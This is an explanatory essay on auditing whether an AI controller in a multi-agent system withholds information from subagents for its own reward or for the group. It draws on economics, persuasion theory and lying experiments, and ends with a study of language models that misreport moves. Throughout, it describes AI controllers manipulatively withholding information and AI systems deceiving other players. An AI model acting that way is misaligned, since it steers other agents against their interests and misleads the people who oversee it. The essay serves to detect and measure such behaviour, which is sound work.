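# Does an AI controller withhold information for itself or for the group? Audits that change its incentives

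## Why an AI controller might limit what other agents see

Many AI systems now consist of several agents, which are programs that choose their own steps toward a goal and send each other messages as they work. Often one AI system, the controller, decides what information the other agents in the system receive. An agent from which the controller withholds information is a restricted agent. Information restriction means withholding, delaying or coarsening true information (coarsening could mean giving a rough figure instead of an exact one). It does not include stating something false. The controller's disclosure policy is the rule it uses to choose who sees what, whether a person wrote that rule or training produced it.

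An everyday example of an AI controller is an orchestrator, a language model that splits a request among subagents. Suppose a client asks an AI system whether to open a shop in a new town. The orchestrator starts three subagents to look into rents, competitors and local demand. Each subagent sees only what the orchestrator copies into its context window, the limited stretch of text that a language model can take into account at once. The orchestrator may send the draft lease to the subagent on rents and a two-line summary to the others. It may also keep the client's own guess from all three until their findings are in.

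Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe the general form of these systems, in which a supervisor assigns subtasks to specialised agents and merges their answers into a single output. They argue that unequal information does no harm while everyone's goals agree. When goals diverge, it produces what economists call agency loss, the gap between the outcome the supervisor intended and the one the system delivers. They worry mainly about subagents that withhold information from the supervisor. A controller can instead withhold information from the subagents, but both cases involve private knowledge and goals that may differ.

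A controller need not be a language model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, give the example of a ride-sharing platform that knows where the riders are, while the drivers decide where to go. Many drivers are freelancers, so the platform cannot simply give them orders, but if it tells them nothing about demand, most will struggle to find profitable trips. It can, however, choose what to show them. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, lists what a governor of information among agents can control, including the content of a disclosure, its timing, and whether everyone or only one recipient sees it. He also describes a governor that learned from rewards which parts of the past to show each agent.

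Some reasons for restricting information are harmless. Context windows are finite, and giving every agent the same information can narrow the group's search. Heydari cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used AI suggestions produced better stories, but the stories were more alike. An orchestrator that needs three independent estimates therefore has good reason not to show each subagent the others' drafts. But if its own reward depended on which answer the group produced, it could also withhold a draft for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

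### One agent alone, and several together

Withholding information from an agent that decides alone usually can't be justified as being for that agent's own good. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) treated a source of evidence as an "experiment", a set of probability distributions with one for each possible state of the world. The observer sees a single draw from the distribution for the actual state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an observer can use it to achieve every result the other allows. Blackwell took this definition from earlier work and showed that it holds whenever adding random noise to the first experiment's signal could produce the second's. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that every decision-maker who updates beliefs correctly therefore does at least as well, in expectation, with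 the more informative signal. Intuitively, an agent with the richer signal can always add the noise itself or ignore the signal.

This guarantee holds only if getting and reading the information uses no resources, the agent reasons well with it, and nobody else reacts to it. A subagent with a crowded context window may not meet the first condition, because reading takes up space in that window. In a group, the reactions of others cause the trouble, because an agent can disregard what it has learned but cannot make the others do the same.

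*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) analyzes traders who face an uncertain future. In its numerical example, everyone has the same tastes, beliefs and goods. Each trader has 100 units of corn now and will later have either 200 (with probability 0.6) or 80. A trader who alone learns the outcome in advance gains at the others' expense. If everyone learns it at once, prices shift, but everyone ends up with the corn they already had and expected utility stays at 9.537. The information therefore has no value to the group, and its value can be negative when traders' holdings differ. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep silent until they had traded.

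A smaller example shows the loss. Agents A and B face two equally likely states of the world. A receives 100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and B receives nothing in state 1 and 100 in state 2. Each values money at its square root, so 100 is worth 10 and 50 is worth 7.07. This makes both averse to risk, so as long as neither knows the state, they will agree to split the money equally. Each is then certain to receive 50.

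If someone announces the state before the agents can agree to share, the agent due 100 units no longer has a reason to share, and the other has nothing to offer in return. Before the announcement, each agent faces an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so its expected utility is 5. The total is still 100 units in either state, but the agents can no longer insure each other. Each would give up as much as 25 of its assured 50 units to prevent the announcement, because the remaining 25 would also give it a utility of 5, the square root of 25.

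The announcement would make no difference if both agents were due their 100 in the same state, because they would have no risk to trade. An agent without a partner expects 5 whether or not it hears the news, in line with Blackwell's result. The announcement is also harmless once the two agents have signed a binding agreement, so a controller that served them would only have to delay the message.

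Insurance is not the only thing that an announcement can spoil. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied a large population of agents who each choose a number. Every agent wants to be close to the true state of the world and also close to what the others choose. The weight r, between 0 and 1, measures the pull toward the others. Being nearer to the crowd than one's rivals is a zero-sum prize, so the welfare of the group depends only on how far the chosen numbers lie from the truth. Each agent sees a private signal x of precision β and a public signal y of precision α, where precision is one divided by the variance of the noise. In equilibrium each chooses

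(αy + β(1 − r)x) / (α + β(1 − r)).

An agent that cared only about the truth would weight the two signals by α and β. The factor (1 − r) shrinks the weight on private knowledge, because the public signal is also a clue to what everyone else will do. Nobody is irrational, yet everyone leans too hard on the announcement, and its errors spread through the whole group. The average squared distance from the truth comes to

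(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

Suppose agents place weight r = 0.75 on matching each other, and their private signals have precision β = 16. With no public signal, the average squared error is 0.0625. A public signal of precision 1 raises it to 0.08. The same signal would have lowered the error to 0.059 if the agents had weighted the public and private signals by precision alone. The error returns to 0.0625 when the public signal's precision reaches 8, and falls below that at higher precision.

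Economists disagree about how much weight this result deserves. Morris and Shin show that better public information always helps when the agents have no private information, and that better private information always helps in their model. The harm requires r above 0.5. Their formula also implies that a small gain in public precision hurts only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one, which is a demanding condition. Svensson (2005), in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that the model in fact favours transparency. Hellwig finds nearly the opposite of the original result for firms that set prices under unequal information, where public announcements always raise welfare and more precise private information may lower it. So a controller cannot justify withholding information by claiming that groups do better with less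 as a general rule. Whether withholding helps depends on the particular agents' payoffs and on what they can do with the information.

### The sender's objective

We still need to know what an informed party will choose to reveal, which is the subject of the theory of Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, as distinct from changing incentives or making an action easier. An informed sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, updates its beliefs correctly and acts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both start from a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with complete evidence she convicts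 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and in three sevenths of cases when he is innocent. The judge then sees incriminating results 60 percent of the time, and she convicts on every one, though each leaves guilt only as likely as innocence. Although the prosecutor reports every result honestly, the judge is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

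In this theory, the prosecutor's desire for convictions is an input that can be replaced with a kinder aim. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), who trained artificial senders and receivers in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a sender may pursue its own reward or the sum of its reward and the receiver's. Wu and colleagues contrast their own model, which allows the sender any aim, with earlier work in which the sender's aim was the total utility of the receivers. Whatever the aim, a disclosure policy is a rule that links what the controller knows to what it sends.

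### Two motives behind one silence

The controller's stake is what the controller gains or loses from a disclosure choice. Group welfare is the sum of the other agents' payoffs, excluding the controller's own (Lin and colleagues' combined objective, by contrast, also counts the sender's reward). Cooperative restriction is withholding that the controller chooses because it makes the other agents better off as a group. Manipulative restriction is withholding that steers other agents for the controller's benefit and against their interests. For an AI system, "because" can mean simply that the disclosure policy would change if a particular payoff changed, without implying an inner life.

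The example of agents A and B can show how hard it is to tell whether a controller withholds information for itself or for the group. In this version, a controller knows today which state will come, and the agents will sign their sharing agreement tomorrow. The controller sends nothing, they sign, and each has a utility of 7.07. If the agents could have done nothing useful with the news, withholding it kept their utility from dropping to 5, and a controller that served group welfare would have done the same.

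The result changes if each agent has a second job open to it, which pays 64 in the state where its usual job pays nothing, and nothing in the other state. An agent can take only one job and has to choose today. If it does not know the state, it will stay with the usual job and share the proceeds, for an expected utility of 7.07 as before. If it hears the news, it will take whichever job pays, and so earn 100 or 64 with equal chances, for an expected utility of 9. Silence now lowers each agent's expected utility by almost 2. Hirshleifer allowed for this, noting that once people can redirect production, the gain from doing so offsets the harm of early news.

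Finally, suppose the developers reward the controller for every agreement signed. An announcement would prevent the agreement in both versions of the story, so a controller that acts for its own reward stays silent in both. This is manipulative restriction when the other job exists. Without the other job, the silence fits neither definition, because the controller acts for its reward but the agents happen to benefit too. In every case, the message log shows that the controller knew the state and did not send it. Even someone who knew all the agents' payoffs could not determine the controller's motive in the version without the other job, since a controller that cared about the group would also stay silent there.

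The theory gives reasons to expect either kind of restriction, but it cannot identify which kind is at work in a given system. Blackwell, Hirshleifer, and Morris and Shin derived how information affects those who receive it. The work on persuasion assumes a particular objective for the sender, whereas a deployed controller's objective is unknown. An audit would have to change the controller's stake and group welfare separately, and record whether what the controller reveals changes with one, both or neither. Published studies supply parts of such an audit, but as of late 2026 none appears to have carried out all of it on an AI controller.

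## How the audit separates self-interest from concern for the group

In the example of agents A and B, the controller knows which state is coming and can announce it or stay silent. An audit gives the controller this choice many times and varies the consequences of silence. Each variation is an incentive perturbation, a change to one payoff while everything else stays the same. The own-stake test changes only the controller's stake, and the welfare test changes only the consequences for the other agents.

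Two numbers describe each version of the choice. P is the controller's gain from withholding information rather than disclosing it, and W is the group's gain, measured as the sum of the two agents' changes in expected utility. If the developers give the controller 2 points for each signed agreement, and A and B sign only if it stays silent, P is +2. If the developers deduct 2 points per agreement instead, P is −2. W is about +4.1 when the agents have no other jobs open to them and about −3.9 when they do. The auditor can therefore vary P and W independently by changing the controller's reward or the agents' access to other jobs.

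### A model of the choice

A controller may not act the same way every time it faces the same choice, so the audit compares how often it withholds. The logistic function is a standard way to link that frequency to the payoffs:

chance of withholding = 1 / (1 + e^−(aP + bW + r)).

The function turns the sum aP + bW + r, which can be any number, into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50 percent, +1 gives 73 percent, +2 gives 88 percent and +4 gives 98 percent. A negative sum gives 100 percent minus the probability for the matching positive sum, so −2 gives 12 percent.

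The coefficient a measures how strongly the controller responds to its own payoff, and b measures how strongly it responds to the group's. A coefficient of 0 means the corresponding payoff makes no difference. A negative b would mean the controller withholds more often when withholding hurts the others. The term r covers whatever favours withholding or disclosure regardless of the payoffs, such as a habit from training or an instruction to send subagents only short summaries. A positive r favours withholding.

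The ratio a/b is an exchange rate: the amount of group welfare the controller gives up for one unit of its own payoff. If withholding earns the controller one more unit and the group loses a/b units, the sum rises by a and falls by b × a/b = a, so it doesn't change. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the exchange rate is 4, so a gain of 1 for the controller offsets a loss of 4 to the group. The rate is meaningful only if P and W use the same units. When b is 0, the ratio has no finite value, so an auditor should also report a and b.

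The logistic form suits language models in particular because of how they generate text. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then draws one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this procedure is mathematically the same as the logit model economists use for human choices, in which random noise is added to each option's utility and a person picks the option with the highest total. If a controller must answer with a single token, A to withhold or B to disclose, its chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of A's score minus B's, all divided by the temperature.

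Doubling the temperature therefore halves a, b and r together. A purely self-interested controller that withheld in 88 percent of runs would now do so in 73 percent, even though its priorities had not changed. The exchange rate stays the same, so it is a better basis for comparing controllers than a alone. Buchanan and Foster's proof covers one-token answers, and a controller that reasons at length before deciding may fit the curve less well. The audit also has to check the assumption that the difference in scores is a weighted sum of P and W, because the proof does not imply it.

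Other features of a controller's behaviour can distort the estimates. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) jointly estimate what a model values and how its choices depart from those values. Their model of behaviour allows for a tendency to repeat earlier actions, a failure to look ahead, and lapses, which are occasional choices unrelated to the payoffs. They argue that an analyst who leaves out these terms may mistake errors for preferences. Suppose a self-interested controller with a = 1 chooses at random in a fifth of runs. It will withhold in about 80 or 20 percent of runs instead of 88 or 12, and an auditor who ignores the lapses will estimate a at 0.7.

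Careful design can prevent some of these distortions. If the controller starts each run with no memory of the others, it has no earlier action to repeat. If P and W arrive at the same moment, a controller that neglects the future will neglect both payoffs equally.

Results from Abels and colleagues also support measuring a and b in disclosure choices themselves. They gave language models 15 standard tests of preferences and had them play three games in which private and group interests conflict. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play, but a model fitted to one game predicted play in the others to some extent. The games concern contributions to a common fund and the use of a shared resource, so even play in these games may not reliably predict what a controller would withhold.

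### Four conditions

The simplest version of the audit sets P and W each at −2 or +2, which makes four conditions. With r = 0, the model predicts these frequencies of withholding:

| Controller | P = −2, W = −2 | P = −2, W = +2 | P = +2, W = −2 | P = +2, W = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely self-interested (a = 1, b = 0) | 12% | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Purely welfare-serving (a = 0, b = 1) | 12% | 88% | 12% | 88% |
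| Mixed (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 12% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Fixed rule (a = 0, b = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The self-interested controller follows its own payoff regardless of the group's, and the welfare-serving controller follows the group's payoff regardless of its own. The mixed controller favors neither choice when the two payoffs conflict. A controller with a fixed rule withholds equally often in all four conditions, though not necessarily in 50 percent of runs. With r = 3, it would withhold in 95 percent of runs in each condition.

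The audit distinguishes the controllers mainly through the conditions in which the payoffs conflict. The self-interested, welfare-serving and mixed controllers all withhold 12 percent of the time when withholding hurts both sides and 88 percent when it helps both. A controller that earns a fixed share of the group's output would face only such cases in ordinary use, and an auditor could not identify its type from even a long log of its past choices, so the auditor has to create the conflict. At P = +2 and W = −2, the controller profits from withholding information that would help the group, so manipulative restriction would appear there. At P = −2 and W = +2, a controller that withholds accepts a loss to protect the others.

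To estimate the coefficients, the auditor converts each frequency p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which recovers the sum aP + bW + r. Moving P from −2 to +2 raises the log-odds by 4a, so a is a quarter of the average rise. The same calculation for W gives b, and the average of all four log-odds gives r.

The model has three unknowns and the audit measures four frequencies, so the extra frequency can test whether the model fits. Suppose a controller withholds for profit only when the group also benefits, at a rate of 88 percent in that condition and 12 percent in the other three. The calculation gives a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and r = −1, which looks like a mixed controller that leans toward disclosure. But those values predict rates of 73, 27, 27 and 5 percent, and enough runs would reveal the mismatch. This controller does not trade one payoff against the other, so an exchange rate between them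 would misdescribe its behavior.

### When a shift counts as evidence

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) works out when the best decision must depend on a given variable. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect chance events, a decision and the decision-maker's utility. An arrow into the decision marks something the decision-maker observes. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that changing the variable's value would change the decision in at least one situation. This requires a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision, carrying information that helps the decision-maker gain utility.

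One of the paper's examples is a program that predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. In this imagined population, race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects later grades, but gender affects neither. An accurate program will respond to race through the school, even though race is not an input. It has no incentive to respond to gender, even though gender is an input. If the university removes the high school from the inputs, the response incentive on race disappears.

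The patterns in the table follow the same logic. Suppose a controller reads both P and W before it decides. If only its own payoff enters its utility, W is useless to it, as gender is to the grade predictor, so W has no response incentive. If group welfare also enters its utility, W can have a response incentive. The diagram doesn't show how much of its own payoff the controller would give up for group welfare because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, their criteria do not cover the relative strength of incentives. That tradeoff has to be estimated from the measured frequencies.

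In practice, a chain of arrows from payoff to decision means that the controller must learn that the payoff has changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes made before an agent settles on its policy from changes made afterwards without the agent's knowledge. In its example, a mouse on ice can go left or right for cheese. If the cheese is usually on the right and an experimenter moves it to the left, the mouse will change direction only if it has found out about the move, for example through repeated trials.

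Most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) are frozen after training. Kenton and colleagues explain that such a policy will not adapt when its actions start having different effects, although training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. A controller that cannot observe its reward will therefore look like a fixed rule unless the auditor retrains it under each payoff. If the auditor does retrain it, the result describes the training process as well as the finished policy. If the controller is a language model, the auditor can usually state the new payoff in the prompt instead of retraining it.

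The audit must change only one payoff at a time. If the controller earns a share of the group's output, a change in W also changes P, and a self-interested controller will appear to care about the others. Kenton and colleagues check whether an agent values something for its own sake by cutting off that thing's later effects and seeing whether the agent still responds to it. In their example, a mouse takes account of how slippery the ice is, but stops once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Similarly, the welfare test has to cut any link from the group's success to the controller's reward. Some links, such as the hope of a favour in return, are harder to find and cut.

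Everything else the controller observes should stay identical, because small differences can matter. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models on choices between investments. They found that moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third investment that was plainly worse than another on offer, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, and their choices changed only when they were close to indifferent, but that is also when an audit works best. The auditor should therefore keep the wording fixed except for one number, and randomise the order and labels of the options.

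Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, report a more serious failure of this kind. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added a sentence in which the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, their test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Similarly, a sentence meant only to tell a controller about its pay might also suggest to it that the information is sensitive.

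Finally, the frequency of withholding must be far enough from 0 and 100 percent for a change in payoff to show. Suppose a self-interested controller with a = 1 also has a strong instruction to withhold, so that r = 6. Raising P from −2 to +2 then increases the frequency only from 98.2 to 99.97 percent, and the controller seems to follow a fixed rule. The auditor can weaken the instruction in every condition or use larger payoffs. For example, at P = −6 this controller would withhold only half the time.

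### The cost of showing that nothing moved

To conclude that a controller is purely self-interested, the audit must show that the controller responds to P and that it does not respond to W. Showing that it does not respond takes far more runs than showing that it does.

Suppose a change in payoff really moves the frequency of withholding from 50 to 65 percent. Auditors usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a shift when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that exists (the test's power). The number of runs they need in each condition is roughly

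(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15²,

or about 170. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent.

An auditor who makes 170 runs per condition and finds exactly 50 percent in both has not shown that the payoff is irrelevant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extends about 11 points either way, so the controller could still have a sizeable response. To show equivalence, the auditor first chooses the largest shift that would be too small to matter, and then shows that the true shift is smaller than that in both directions. For a margin of 5 points, with no true shift at all, the requirement is

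(1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05²,

or about 1,700 runs per condition, ten times as many. If the controller actually shifts by 2 points, which still lies within the margin, the number doubles to about 3,400.

Even a successful equivalence test does not rule out a small concern for the group. Take a controller with a = 1 and r = 0. If the auditor runs the welfare test with P at 0, the controller starts near 50 percent, and a shift of less than 5 points means that b is below about 0.05 and the exchange rate is above 20. With P at +2, the controller starts near 88 percent, where the curve is flatter, and the same 5 points would allow b to be as high as 0.12. The controller might then refuse to cost the group more than about eight units to gain one for itself. An auditor who wants a firm conclusion about b should therefore first choose a value of P that starts the controller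 near 50 percent.

These calculations also treat every run as independent. A language model at very low temperature gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, so 1,700 repetitions would reveal little more than one. Even at higher temperatures, repeating a scenario shows only how the controller behaves in that scenario. To generalise, the auditor needs many different scenarios and has to account for the similarity between runs of the same scenario.

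### From payoffs to motives

A response to P shows that the controller's own reward influenced what it disclosed. Manipulative restriction also requires that the withholding steer the other agents and go against their interests. When P = +2 and W = +2, a self-interested controller's silence benefits the others, so only the runs in which the group lost can support a charge of manipulation.

Steering needs a separate test, because a controller that pays a small fee for each message might stay silent just to save the fee, whatever the other agents do. Ward and colleagues propose a way to tell which effects of an action were the reason for it. They imagine that an outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does. If some other action would then suit the agent just as well, the agent acted to cause that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys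 Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if something else were certain to wreck Alice's car, so the loss of her car was a side effect.

To apply this to the controller that earns 2 points per agreement, an auditor can guarantee that A and B will sign whether or not they hear the news. A controller that kept quiet to get their signatures then no longer has that reason to, while one that was saving message fees will stay silent. By the same reasoning, a controller with a = 1 and b = 0 does not intend the group's loss, just as Bob does not intend Alice's. Its silence can still be manipulative restriction, because the definition does not require the controller to want the others to lose. A controller that sought their loss would have a negative b.

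A self-interested pattern may also come from an instruction. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that its goal was to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped if the user had already said the word, and kept hinting if the user had said "apple". Their test counted this as intending the user to say "banana", though the goal came from the prompt. In the audit, an instruction to withhold would raise r, and an instruction to earn as much as possible would raise a. Withholding might do the same damage to the restricted agents whether or not it came from an instruction, but the remedy for instructed withholding is to change the instruction. Repeating the four conditions without the instruction would show how much of a remains.

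A controller that serves the group may withhold news because it wrongly believes the news would do harm, and it would then look like one that exploits the group. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats beliefs, desires and actions as linked parts of any explanation of behaviour. Researchers see an AI system's actions but are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, so many explanations remain possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges whether an agent pursues a goal by considering what the agent believes as well as what is true. The audit narrows the possible explanations by stating P and W outright. In separate runs, the auditor can ask the controller to calculate both payoffs to check that it understands them.

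### What behaviour cannot reveal

Some uncertainty about intentions would remain even with unlimited ordinary data. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI that chooses actions using an internal model of the world. They assume that this model correctly predicts the results of each action in the environment where observers watch the AI. Observers see the AI's inputs, its actions and the results, but not the model.

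Bellot and colleagues ask whether such observers could tell that the AI "intends" to be fair, meaning that in the AI's own model, a person would have had the same expected outcome if that person had belonged to a different group. The fairness gap is the difference between the two expected outcomes, and the AI intends to be fair if the gap is zero in every situation. With outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, Bellot and colleagues prove that the gap can lie anywhere between −m and 1 − m, where m is the average outcome that observers see for people in the original group. If m is 0.7, the gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Observers can never conclude that the AI intends to be unfair, because the range always includes zero, or that it comes close to being fair, because the range is always one unit wide.

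Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm. Bellot and colleagues count an action as harmful to a person who would have done better under a default action, and they show that observations limit how much harm the AI can expect. Suppose restricted agents succeed 60 percent of the time when a controller discloses information and 50 percent when it withholds it. Withholding must then turn success into failure in at least 10 percent of cases. It could do so in as many as 50 percent if it also turns failure into success in 40 percent. A controller could believe any figure from 10 to 50 percent, and its predictions would match the observed results equally well.

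The audit has an advantage over Bellot and colleagues' observers because it changes the environment, while they watch only one. Bellot and colleagues show that data from several environments can narrow the range of decisions an AI might make in a new one. The audit's task is also easier because it only has to measure whether disclosure changes with a payoff, which an auditor can see, and not how the controller represents the alternatives.

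Extrapolating beyond the tested conditions is riskier. In one example, Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that chooses between two treatments, and construct two internal models that agree on everything observers have seen. When a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure fixed, one model implies that the first treatment works in 20 percent of cases and the second in 80 percent, while the other implies 80 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. Nobody could tell from the earlier record which treatment the AI would choose. Likewise, a controller that shared freely with P at ±2 might behave differently if much more was at stake, or if it understood the situation in an unexpected way.

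Inferring intentions from the observed changes requires further assumptions. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches an agent's real reasons if the agent makes the best possible choice under every change and switches only when it gains from switching. Kenton and colleagues rely on similar assumptions to identify what an agent values. No language model meets these assumptions exactly, as the refusal to translate suggests.

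An auditor can also choose the wrong payoffs. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that behavioural measures of goals depend on their designers' assumptions about goals and agents, including the assumption that the possible goals can be listed in advance. The audit lists only two. A controller with a different goal, such as treating all agents equally or avoiding blame, might ignore both P and W and so look like a fixed rule. One that favoured agent A over agent B could also go undetected, because W is a sum and A's gains would offset B's losses.

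Bellot and colleagues consider a related difficulty, in which an AI pursues a hidden stand-in for the goal that observers measure. If observers know nothing about how the two are related, they can infer nothing about the AI's choices in new situations. The "points" in an audit may mean little to a language model, and a value of *a* near zero would then show indifference to points, not a lack of self-interest. A simple check is to offer the controller a choice between more and fewer points when no information is at stake. If it doesn't take the larger number, the own-stake test needs a different reward.

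An auditor who meets these conditions can claim that a particular controller, with particular instructions and within a stated range of payoffs, withheld information more often when withholding brought it more reward, and that its response to group welfare was smaller than a stated amount. If the controller kept withholding when this hurt the others, and stopped once their behaviour no longer affected its reward, the auditor would have good evidence of manipulative restriction in those situations. Applying the claim to deployment also requires that the controller not behave differently because it recognises a test.

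## Lying experiments that varied the liar's gain and the victim's loss separately

Economists faced the same problem as the audit in earlier experiments on lying. A person who tells the truth when a lie would pay may care about the listener or may dislike lying, and researchers cannot tell which from one choice.

In *Deception* (2005), Gneezy paired students anonymously as sender and receiver and offered each pair two options. Option A always paid the receiver more than B did, and option B always paid the sender more than A did. Only the sender knew these payments. The sender sent one of two messages, saying either that A would earn the receiver more or that B would. The receiver then chose an option, which determined what both were paid. A message in favour of B was therefore a lie.

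Gneezy also ran a dictator game, in which one person decides the outcome for both. The dictators chose between the same pairs of payments as the senders but sent no message, so they didn't need to lie. In the table, the sender's or dictator's payment comes first.

| Treatment | Option A | Option B | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
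| 2 | $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

Between Gneezy's first and second treatments, the receiver's loss from a successful lie rises from $1 to $10 while the sender's gain stays at $1, and the share of senders who lie falls by about half. Between the second and third, the sender's gain rises from $1 to $10 while the receiver's loss stays at $10, and the share who lie triples. The first comparison works like the audit's welfare test and the second like its own-stake test, except that the senders are people rather than an AI controller, and they lie rather than withhold information. Gneezy had no treatment with a large gain and a small loss, so the experiment cannot test whether the two effects add up in the way the logistic model assumes.

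About four in five receivers followed the message, and most senders expected them to. A sender who expected the receiver to do the opposite of what the message said could have deceived by telling the truth, and a count of false messages would have missed it. Auditors of a controller also have to establish what the controller expects the other agents to do with its messages.

### Lies that help the listener

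In all three treatments, the liar gained and the receiver lost. *White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) added lies that benefit the receiver. The sender saw the roll of a die and reported a number to the receiver, who then guessed the roll. Only the sender knew what a right or wrong guess would pay.

About a third of senders told a lie that would cost them $1 and bring the receiver $10. They resemble a controller that withholds information to its own detriment because the group does better without it. About a third of senders told the truth even when a lie would have brought them and the receiver $10 each. Since both would have gained from the lie, this suggests that those senders disliked lying itself, which would be a negative *r* in the audit's model.

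Erat and Gneezy also found that women told fewer lies than men when the lie hurt the receiver, but more when it helped the receiver at the liar's expense. A stronger dislike of lying would have reduced both kinds. The women seem instead to have given more weight to the receiver's payoff, which nobody could have inferred from harmful lies alone.

### Wanting the outcome and being willing to lie for it

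Gneezy's results could mean that each sender weighs the gain against the harm and lies if the balance is good enough. Hurkens and Kartik (2009) argued that the results also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome of lying to the outcome of honesty. In this account, the amounts affect whether someone lies only by changing which outcome they prefer.

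If a share *q* of senders is willing to lie, this hypothesis predicts that the share who lie will be *q* times the share who chose option B in the dictator game. With *q* = 0.53, the predicted rates for the three treatments are 35, 22 and 48 percent, and Gneezy observed 36, 17 and 52. Each treatment had only 75 senders, so chance could easily account for gaps of 4 or 5 points. On this account, lying became rarer in the second treatment because fewer people wanted an extra dollar that cost someone else ten. Their willingness to lie for something they wanted need not have changed.

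An auditor who overlooked this possibility could report a misleading exchange rate. The logistic model gives about 1.65 for the lying figures, meaning that the average sender accepts a loss of $1.65 to the receiver for each extra dollar the sender gains. It gives about 2.6 for the dictators. If Hurkens and Kartik are right, the lower figure does not describe any sender, because about half would not lie for any gain and the rest care as little about the receiver as the dictators do.

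Larger gains would help separate the two accounts. If a lie gained the sender $50 and cost the receiver $10, nearly every dictator would presumably take the $50, so the two-type account predicts that lying would level off at about 53 percent. The logistic model, extended that far, predicts that almost everyone would lie. Offering the same person several different gains would also help. Under the two-type account, someone who tells the truth at a small gain, despite preferring the dishonest outcome, should not start lying as the gain grows.

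The audit therefore needs a control that measures the controller's preference over outcomes apart from its preference over disclosure. In the example of agents A and B, the controller earns 2 points if they sign the agreement, and they lose by signing when other jobs are available. The auditor can let the controller choose between these two results directly:

- the agents sign, and the controller receives 2 points;
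- each agent takes the job that pays, and the controller receives nothing.

Neither case involves a message, and the agents' payoffs are the same as in the disclosure runs. Gneezy carried out a dictator's choice with only 80 percent probability, because a lie did not always persuade the receiver. The auditor should likewise set the probability of carrying out a choice to the chance that silence leads to an agreement.

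A controller might choose the signed agreement in 90 percent of these direct choices but withhold the news in only 50 percent of disclosure runs. It would then favour gaining points at the agents' expense but tend to avoid withholding news to get them. If the two rates were equal, having to withhold the news would not seem to affect its choice. If it withheld the news more often than it chose the agreement directly, it would favour silence for some other reason, such as a habit of sending short messages. Without the direct choices for comparison, an auditor could wrongly attribute the first controller's disclosures to a preference for the group's benefit.

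A single language model can also behave like a mixed population. It might never withhold medical information but always maximize its own payoff in other scenarios, and the pooled results would look like a gradual trade-off. Gneezy saw each sender choose only once, but an auditor can repeat each scenario many times, so the pattern should be visible in how often the model withholds information in each scenario.

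### Language models that misreport a move

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) is an early study of this kind on language models. Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model played games in which two players choose between A and B. The model chose first, then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who chose last. Taylor and Bergen counted the message as a misrepresentation if it named the option the model had not chosen. The prompts did not tell the models to deceive.

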